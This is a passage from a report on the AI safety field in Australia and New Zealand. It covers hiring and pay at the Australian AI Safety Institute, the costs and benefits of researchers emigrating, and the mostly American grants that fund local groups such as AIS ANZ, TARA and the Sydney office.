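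Universities offer a few more places, including in Seth Lazar's group in Canberra and Daniel Murfet's in Melbourne. In Adelaide, the Australian Institute for Machine Learning set up a Responsible AI Research Centre and recruited a programme manager for it from a Melbourne university (AIML, 2025). Much of the work at such centres may concern fairness or reliability more than extreme risks. But a university group can keep people in the country for the three or four years of a doctorate, longer than any other arrangement in the field.

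The Australian AISI is the employer most likely to change the picture, and it has advertised the most. Freeman, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Join the Founding Team*, summarised its first hiring round, which opened in December 2025. Besides the general manager, it covered these posts:

| Post | Salary (A$) | Experience sought |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research and testing | 180,000–200,000 | 5+ years of empirical research |
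| Research scientist (several) | 122,000–173,000 | 3+ years of empirical research, 5+ if senior |
| Engineer (several) | 122,000–173,000 | 3+ years with advanced AI systems, 5+ if senior |
| Risk specialist, higher grade | 122,000–130,000 | Experience in AI safety, security or governance |
| Risk specialist, lower grade | 99,000–107,000 | Interest or experience in the same fields |

The pay is respectable, with the lowest research scientist salary above the MATS stipend of about A$107,000 a year at mid-2026 exchange rates. MATS also covers housing, though. Large American AI companies pay researchers several times as much.

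The national institute would let people work remotely, and the advert for its scientists, *AI Safety Research Scientist* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), lists eight cities, including Perth, Darwin and Hobart. A programmer in Perth would have to move to take TARA but could in principle work for the institute from home.

The experience requirements are the larger problem for the region's training programmes, because fourteen Saturdays and a project do not amount to three years of empirical research. Freeman and colleagues, writing for Good Ancestors and with no formal connection to the institute, urged people to apply even if they did not meet every requirement, and said that experience with freely downloadable models should count. Even so, the only post clearly open to a newcomer was the lower-grade risk specialist, which involves more policy than coding. A TARA graduate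 who wants to test models for the Australian government may need to spend a few years in London first.

There won't be many posts either. *AI on a budget* (Dudley-Nicholson, June 2026) reported that only A$3.5 million of the institute's four-year budget of A$29.9 million was for the first year, which leaves A$8.8 million a year for the next three. If half goes on staff and each person costs A$200,000 including superannuation and other overheads, the institute could employ about 22 people. Both assumptions are guesses. That is roughly as many people as there may be Australian MATS alumni, and some of the staff will be policy specialists who have never trained a model.

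The minister, Tim Ayres, told senators that the institute was recruiting more staff. It also works with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, which may have some of the testing jobs. The planned AI safety regulator would need its own investigators, but Information Age reported that the government would not put its national AI standards to parliament until 2027. Anyone finishing a course in 2026 would have to wait for those jobs.

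New Zealand has no AI safety institute and no known organisation dedicated to technical AI safety. New Zealanders can move to Sydney and apply to Lyptus or Harmony, but they can't apply to the AISI.

### Is leaving a success or a loss?

When Kidd paid for the first two months of the Sydney office, one of his reasons was that Australians can get American and British work visas "relatively easily" and so can move to the Bay Area and London for AI safety work. The thinking is that AI risk is global, so people in Brisbane are safer if a researcher from there helps a San Francisco laboratory find a dangerous flaw. The researcher will probably also find more flaws where the models, computing power and senior colleagues are.

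The MATS alumni survey partly supports the claim about colleagues. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents chose greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Someone can bring skills, a CV and a reference back to Sydney, but connections are harder to use from there because they depend partly on seeing people.

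Emigrants can also help from abroad. Kidd has funded TARA, the Sydney office and travel to the New Zealand conference, which he could hardly have done from a physics department in Brisbane. If a few of the other Australians from MATS did as much, the region might gain more than if they had stayed. But he may well be the exception, and people notice emigrants who send money back more than those who lose touch.

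Good Ancestors made the opposite case when it encouraged people to apply to the AISI. Freeman and colleagues argued that a candidate in Australia is "less replaceable" because the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up is likely to be larger where fewer people are trained. Overseas application figures support this. About 2,200 people applied for around 120 places in the summer 2026 round of MATS, so most of those places could probably have gone to someone almost as good.

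This argument is about how much better a researcher would be than the runner-up, but the importance of the job also matters. Suppose a researcher would do a job in London 2% better than the runner-up and a job in Canberra 10% better. London is still the better choice if the work there matters more than five times as much. It might, since Britain's institute has an annual budget of A$120 million, about 16 times the Australian average, and tests more of the most advanced models. But this is not obvious, because one good adviser in a small institute may influence a government that would otherwise have nobody to ask.

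That need for someone to ask is the strongest reason to want people at home. Kidd thought Australia might help the United States and China reach agreements on AI, or use its membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to help track foreign projects. A government would want its own citizens for that work, and it cannot hire them on short notice if they have all taken jobs in California. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, argued for a much larger budget for the institute. She wrote that A$100 million a year, about 13 times the current average, could attract leading researchers and engineers, and that institutes build their reputations early.

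The loss is easiest to see in volunteer groups, such as the effective altruism group in Auckland that lapsed when its organisers left. A large city with many trained people can replace an organiser in a month, but in Christchurch or Brisbane there may be no one to take over, and beginners who would have come to the meetups may never hear of the field. When an experienced researcher leaves, the region also loses a possible mentor, and AIS ANZ's technical members said they lacked mentors most.

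The argument that Australia loses its investment in the training is weaker. Donors and volunteers provided TARA's places for free, and Kidd, who paid for the pilot, expected some graduates to leave. Taxpayers contributed to participants' university degrees, but the same is true of other Australian graduates who move to London.

People who leave also do not always keep working on safety. An earlier MATS alumni analysis listed three alumni as working or interning on AI capabilities, two of them in jobs that involved pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic. Some people think any job at a safety-minded developer is useful, while others think such work brings dangerous AI sooner. Graduates who stay in Melbourne may also return to ordinary software work, which does no harm but does not contribute to AI safety.

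The case for leaving would be stronger if Australians overseas were doing work that other candidates could not have done as well, and if many of them hired, taught or funded people in the region. It would be stronger still if a fair number came back after a few years. The case for staying would be stronger if local employers could not fill their posts, or if groups often closed when an organiser emigrated. The AISI already has some of this evidence, since it knows how many qualified people applied for each post and how long the posts stayed empty.

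The adverts suggest that newcomers who want technical work have few options at present. They can look for remote work, start something with a grant, or go abroad for experience that the local institute will later ask for. If that is right, how many people return matters more than how many leave, and a count taken 12 months after a course would overstate the loss because it would miss those who return later. The institute's first 20 or so hires would be a useful early sample if the department published how many of them had been working overseas.

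## Who pays

Most of these groups' money comes from the United States, in grants that usually last two months to two years. Australians and New Zealanders contribute mainly rooms and unpaid work. Few of the groups publish full accounts, so any list of their grants is incomplete.

### Grants on record

Manifund's donors provided the budget for Ryan Kidd's grants. Brayden McLean, who works at Anthropic, gave as an individual. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps.

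| Recipient | Sum | Date | Funder | Funder's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS ANZ (director's first year) | Not public | May 2024 | LTFF | Britain and US |
| EAGxAustralasia | £160,000 | 2024 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Britain and US |
| Australian AI Safety Forum | US$20,000 | 2024 | Open Philanthropy | US |
| TARA pilot | US$14,901 | Late 2024 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | US |
| Good Ancestors | US$580,236 over two years | December 2024 | Open Philanthropy | US |
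| SASH | US$5,167 | Early 2025 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | US |
| SASS | US$38,000 | June 2025 | AISTOF | Probably US |
| AIS ANZ | "Over 100K" for 18 months | By early 2026 | Coefficient Giving | US |
| SASS | US$10,000 | June 2026 | Brayden McLean | Probably US |
| New Zealand conference | About US$15,000 | 2026 | Manifund, BlueDot Impact, AIS ANZ | US, Britain, Australia |
| Australian AI Safety Forum | Not public | July 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Australia |

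Kyriacos did not state the size of the LTFF grant in his later requests. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, reports that the fund usually gives between US$5,000 and US$200,000. He asked for US$121,070 to keep the network running for another year, so a grant of around US$100,000 is plausible. The Coefficient figure is also unclear, because AI Safety ANZ wrote "over 100K" without naming a currency.

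The EAGx grant, worth A$303,837, is the largest for any single event. *EAGxAustralasia 2024 Public Report* puts spending at A$128,509 by early December, with travel support and staff costs counted separately. The report does not name the funder beside the grant figure, but it was almost certainly the Centre for Effective Altruism, since the grant was in pounds.

Hutton and Loughhead's *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* puts the cost per attendee at A$577 in 2023, A$655 in 2024 and A$683 in 2025. Attendance fell each year, to 242 in 2025. Multiplying the two gives a total of between A$160,000 and A$170,000 every year. The conference costs about the same however many people attend, so the funder pays more per person when attendance falls.

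TARA has not named the funder of either of its 2026 rounds. At the pilot's cost per extra participant and the teachers' pay given in TARA's *One week left* (2026), a round with three teachers and 78 participants would cost about A$73,000 (over US$50,000) before paying the director or programme manager. That is more than three times Kidd's grant for the pilot. Castaing and Gardner-Challis had called funding their main constraint in TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, so someone has evidently funded them since.

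### How the money gets here

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. It works roughly as follows:

1. Donors give to the programme, or to a particular regrantor, and contribute 5% to Manifund's own budget.
2. Manifund gives each regrantor a pot to award and adds to it if their grants look good.
3. A project posts a public request with a minimum and a target.
4. A regrantor who likes it pledges money and explains why on the same page. Members of the public can pledge too.
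5. If the pledges reach the minimum and Manifund approves the project, it gets the money. Otherwise the donors get it back.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away US$2 million in 2025. Its main argument is that someone's first US$100,000 of grants will often be better spent than a professional's last US$100,000, because each person knows about a few good projects that a foundation would miss. It relies most on the example of a 2023 grant of US$143,000 from Kidd and three others to Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received a US$160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund was raising money when it chose that example, and a bigger funder's approval is only indirect evidence that the research is good.

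Grant size is a better reason for projects in Sydney or Christchurch to use Manifund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient in 2025, worth about US$400 million, and 234 grants through Manifund, worth about US$6 million. The averages are about US$1.8 million and US$26,000. A request for US$20,000 to run a shared office is normal on Manifund but tiny for Coefficient.

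A project also needs an organisation that can receive its money. SASS uses Good Ancestors as its fiscal sponsor, and the Sydney AI Safety Space describes the sponsor as "a non-US charity with 501c3 equivalence determination". Section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code covers charities. An American private foundation normally has two ways to avoid a tax penalty when it gives to a foreign organisation. It can investigate the recipient, sign an agreement on how the money may be used, and collect reports until the recipient has spent it. Or it can rely on an equivalence determination, which is written advice from a qualified tax adviser that the recipient would count as a public charity under American rules.

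Under the second option, a foundation can support a desk in Chippendale with little more paperwork than one in California. The determination generally doesn't entitle individual Americans to a tax deduction for direct gifts to Good Ancestors, so they would normally give through an American charity.

Good Ancestors also depends on overseas money. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy* reproduces the entry for Open Philanthropy's two grants, which pay for advocacy in Australia on policies to reduce catastrophic risks. The two-year funding runs out around the end of 2026. SASS's money is separate from its sponsor's, but the office would have to find a new sponsor if Good Ancestors shrank or closed. Staff of the Australian AISI also use this office, so they work in a space whose money passes through an organisation that lobbies the government about AI. A sponsor that only holds the money has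 little influence over who works alongside whom, but the institute's staff would be wise to declare the arrangement.

### The 2025 gap at AIS ANZ

In March 2025, Kyriacos warned that the network was two months from becoming volunteer-only again and asked for US$121,070 to keep it going for another 12 months. His salary accounted for US$96,000, or 79%. The other US$25,070 was for events, services and marketing, including a 20% margin for unexpected costs.

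Kyriacos justified asking for a salary of A$150,000 by noting that it was A$10,000 less than he had earned in a corporate job three years earlier, and that he was the only earner in a family of three. He also listed six advertised jobs at organisations in or near the field, paying from US$70,000 to US$180,000. Most were with overseas employers, so the Australian AISI is a better comparison. Its pay range for research scientists includes A$150,000.

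The US$121,070 did not come through Manifund. Kyriacos's account there, under the name Yanni, lists the grants for TARA and the first Sydney office but not this money. No funder has explained why. Two months is a short time to raise a year's salary, and the LTFF, the obvious candidate to renew, has the equivalent of one full-time employee.

The outcome was less drastic than the warning because the activities split up. AISTOF's grant kept the office open from June 2025, TARA became a separate organisation, and the network eventually got its grant from Coefficient. In mid-2026, Kerrison listed that grant among the money raised in the previous 12 months, so the network's funding gap could have lasted anywhere from a few weeks to more than six months.

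If the Coefficient grant is in US dollars and only just over 100,000, it provides about US$67,000 a year, a little over half of what Kyriacos had asked for, and it has to pay two people. But "over 100K" could also mean a much larger sum.

The gap also made it possible to test Kyriacos's claim that a full-time director had multiplied the network's impact. Comparing AIS ANZ's subscriber and meetup counts for December 2025 with his from March would show whether growth slowed without one, but AIS ANZ does not appear to have released the December counts.

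### What two offices need from donors

| | Sydney (SASS) | Christchurch (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for a year | US$56,000 for the office | NZ$31,800 for rent and running costs |
| Fees from members | US$14,000 expected | NZ$6,000 promised, NZ$36,000 a year at target |
| Share of that cost | 25% | 19% promised, 113% at target |
| Cash in hand | US$33,000 | None reported |
| Minimum or full request | US$20,000 | US$18,900 |

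In Sydney, fees cover a quarter of SASS's rent and existing cash covers most of the rest, leaving a US$9,000 shortfall. SASS is requesting US$20,000 because its directors also need a buffer of about US$11,000 for events, insurance, refreshments and the sponsor's fee.

If the rent, buffer and fees stay the same the following year and the directors have used up their reserve, donors would have to provide US$53,000, more than two and a half times the current minimum request of US$20,000. Someone reading the appeal quickly might mistake the US$20,000 for the annual cost of keeping the office open.

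Higher fees could close some of the gap. The rent is US$7,000 a year for each of the eight desks in use on an average day. Split among 20 members, the total rent is US$2,800 each, or about US$233 a month, and members now pay about a quarter of that on average. FAR.AI or another overseas employer could probably afford the full price for its staff, but a student or someone between jobs could not, and SASS advertises the space as free. Charging employers and keeping the space free for everyone else would be a sensible compromise, if the directors don't already do it.

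**Christchurch.** Humphrey equated her target of 12 paying members with NZ$3,000 a month, or NZ$250 each. On Manifund she gives the first two members' commitment once as "$500 NZD per month" and once as "$500 NZD per month total". The second is almost certainly right, because it also comes to NZ$250 each. The two pledges therefore cover a sixth of the monthly target. As of late August 2026, no donor had bid.

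Member fees would more than pay for the space once they reached the target of NZ$3,000 a month. But even if they rose steadily from NZ$500 in November 2026 to NZ$3,000 in July 2027 and stayed there until the end of October, members would pay NZ$24,750 in the first year, about NZ$7,000 less than the rent. Humphrey did not intend fees to pay the first year's rent, and wanted to use them for daily expenses and a reserve for 2028.

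A donor might therefore offer to cover the shortfall instead of the whole lease. That would cost about a quarter as much and leave members with more reason to recruit others. But under the plan, Nelson AI Sandbox, a very small charity, would have to take the risk that the members don't come.

### Support that grant lists miss

The Sydney Knowledge Hub contributed more to the first office than the grants suggest. According to Kyriacos, it quoted US$31,002 a year after covering half the operating costs. Kidd's US$5,167 paid for exactly two months at that price, so the Knowledge Hub was in effect matching him dollar for dollar. It also proposed investing about $100,000 in the fit-out, but neither party has published what the Knowledge Hub eventually spent.

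The offer implies a full cost of about US$62,000 a year, close to the US$56,000 SASS now expects to pay. SASS's request includes no subsidy from a landlord. If SASS no longer has one, the move to Chippendale replaced a local contribution of about US$31,000 a year with money the directors have to raise, mostly abroad.

Free rooms matter for smaller projects too. Hiring rooms would have added more than a quarter to the cost of TARA's pilot. The 2025 effective altruism summit in Christchurch also had a free venue. According to EANZ, the national effective altruism organisation, tickets, a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism and an anonymous NZ$3,000 travel gift covered the rest. The organisers spent less than planned and returned over NZ$10,000 to the Centre.

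Volunteers' time is harder to value. One guide is the estimate by SASS's directors that the part-time manager they want would cost US$15,000 a year, slightly more than all the members' fees. TARA's organisers expected that work volunteers had done on the pilot would have to be paid for in future rounds.

Some funding that looks local originally came from abroad. AIS ANZ, which relied on the Coefficient grant at the time, put NZ$4,900 into the New Zealand conference for the venue, insurance and tickets for speakers and volunteers, and paid Humphrey a part-time salary to organise it. Ticket sales did bring in local money, but only NZ$1,970 from 13 people in the first month.

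The Australian government has begun to fund activities related to the grassroots groups' work, though not the groups themselves. The industry department is a sponsor of the 2026 Forum, but the Gradient Institute does not give the amount. The department's AI Safety Institute also backs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute for alignment research around the world. The fund might one day pay a Sydney researcher, but it is not meant for monthly dinners or Saturday courses.

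### Minderoo

The Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the mining magnate Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, is the most obvious Australian candidate to fund this work. It employs a head of existential threats, and on 14 May 2026 it brought AI experts and three ministers, including the deputy prime minister, to a roundtable at Parliament House.

There is no public sign that the Minderoo Foundation funds any of the groups covered here. Its *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026) mentions no grants and lists no attendees from AIS ANZ, TARA, SASS or Good Ancestors. Most attendees came from universities, government, consultancies and policy institutes. Minderoo could have donated privately, but grantees usually thank a donor that well known.

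The omission is a little odd, because the participants wanted things these groups are trying to provide. They discussed building Australia's capacity to test AI models, which they thought would enlarge the technical workforce, and felt that the AISI needed more resources. TARA already teaches people to test models and would be a cheap way to start. But most of the roundtable's immediate priorities were about privacy, scams and the liability of online platforms, and a foundation with those priorities could reasonably find the grassroots groups too focused on extreme risks.

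### Is the dependence a problem?

The most immediate worry is that SASS, AIS ANZ and the Christchurch space may all be looking for money at once, from much the same people. SASS's budget runs to July 2027, about when AIS ANZ's grant probably ends and the Christchurch space would need its 12 members. Each would find a rejection harder to survive if the others were also short of money.

Groups seeking AI safety grants have few people to ask. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts one full-time member of staff each at AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF for these grants, and warns that the LTFF is in a transitional period that may delay funding. Coefficient has 70 and accounted for roughly 72% of the giving the bulletin lists for 2025. It also funds AIS ANZ and has donated to BlueDot, two of the New Zealand conference's three backers, so a change in its funding could affect both.

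Exchange rates are a smaller risk that the groups cannot control. Kyriacos's request was based on a rate of about 64 US cents to the Australian dollar, and SASS's mid-2026 request on a rate of nearly 72. At the later rate, a US$121,070 grant would be worth about A$20,000 less, a difference large enough to pay for the whole TARA pilot.

Kidd's other roles raise a different concern. He disclosed that he was already an adviser to AIS ANZ when he funded TARA and the first office. He has since become an adviser to TARA. He also runs MATS, which TARA's organisers want their graduates to join, so he stands to gain better applicants if the course succeeds.

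Kidd defended the TARA grant by saying that he probably knew the Australian talent pool better than other funders, and that US$459 to US$596 per participant was cheap. Both points are fair. Kyriacos had designed the course for people Kidd had been meeting at Australian conferences for five years, and a foundation employee new to the area would have needed weeks to learn what Kidd already knew. Kidd also posted his reservations, including that the office would soon need a larger funder. AISTOF became that funder within months, which suggests that his judgement was not just loyalty to friends.

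This arrangement is most likely to disadvantage people Kidd has never met. An organiser in Perth or Brisbane who doesn't go to the conferences has to persuade a stranger in writing, while Kyriacos could rely on a reputation. Adding regrantors with ties to the region would help more than asking Kidd to step back, since TARA and SASH might have had no early funding without him.

Money from the AI industry is likely to become a larger issue. McLean's US$10,000 is modest, and his Q&A at the office suggests he took an interest in the people there. But Manifund expects Anthropic and OpenAI staff to give a lot of money to AI safety, and it wants employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. A Sydney group that tests those companies' models, or campaigns for laws to restrain them, would then depend on people whose wealth rises with the companies' value. Even sincere donors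 may be slow to fund a campaign to halt their employer's work.

Overseas funders also have little reason to care where a trained researcher ends up. Kidd even counted easy visas in favour of his grants, and it would be odd for an American donor to pay extra to keep someone in Melbourne. An Australian foundation or government would have a reason to help people stay by funding local posts or fellowships that end in a job. The groups can ask overseas donors to fund these, but they will be competing with proposals to do the same research sooner in London.

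Changing this would not take a large donor. AIS ANZ needs between US$67,000 and US$121,000 a year, depending on whether the Coefficient grant or Kyriacos's request is the better guide. SASS would need about US$53,000 once its reserve is gone, and Christchurch's lease would cost US$18,900. These add up to roughly A$195,000 to A$270,000 a year, not counting TARA or EAGx. The lower figure is less than the top salary the Australian AISI offered its head of research and testing.
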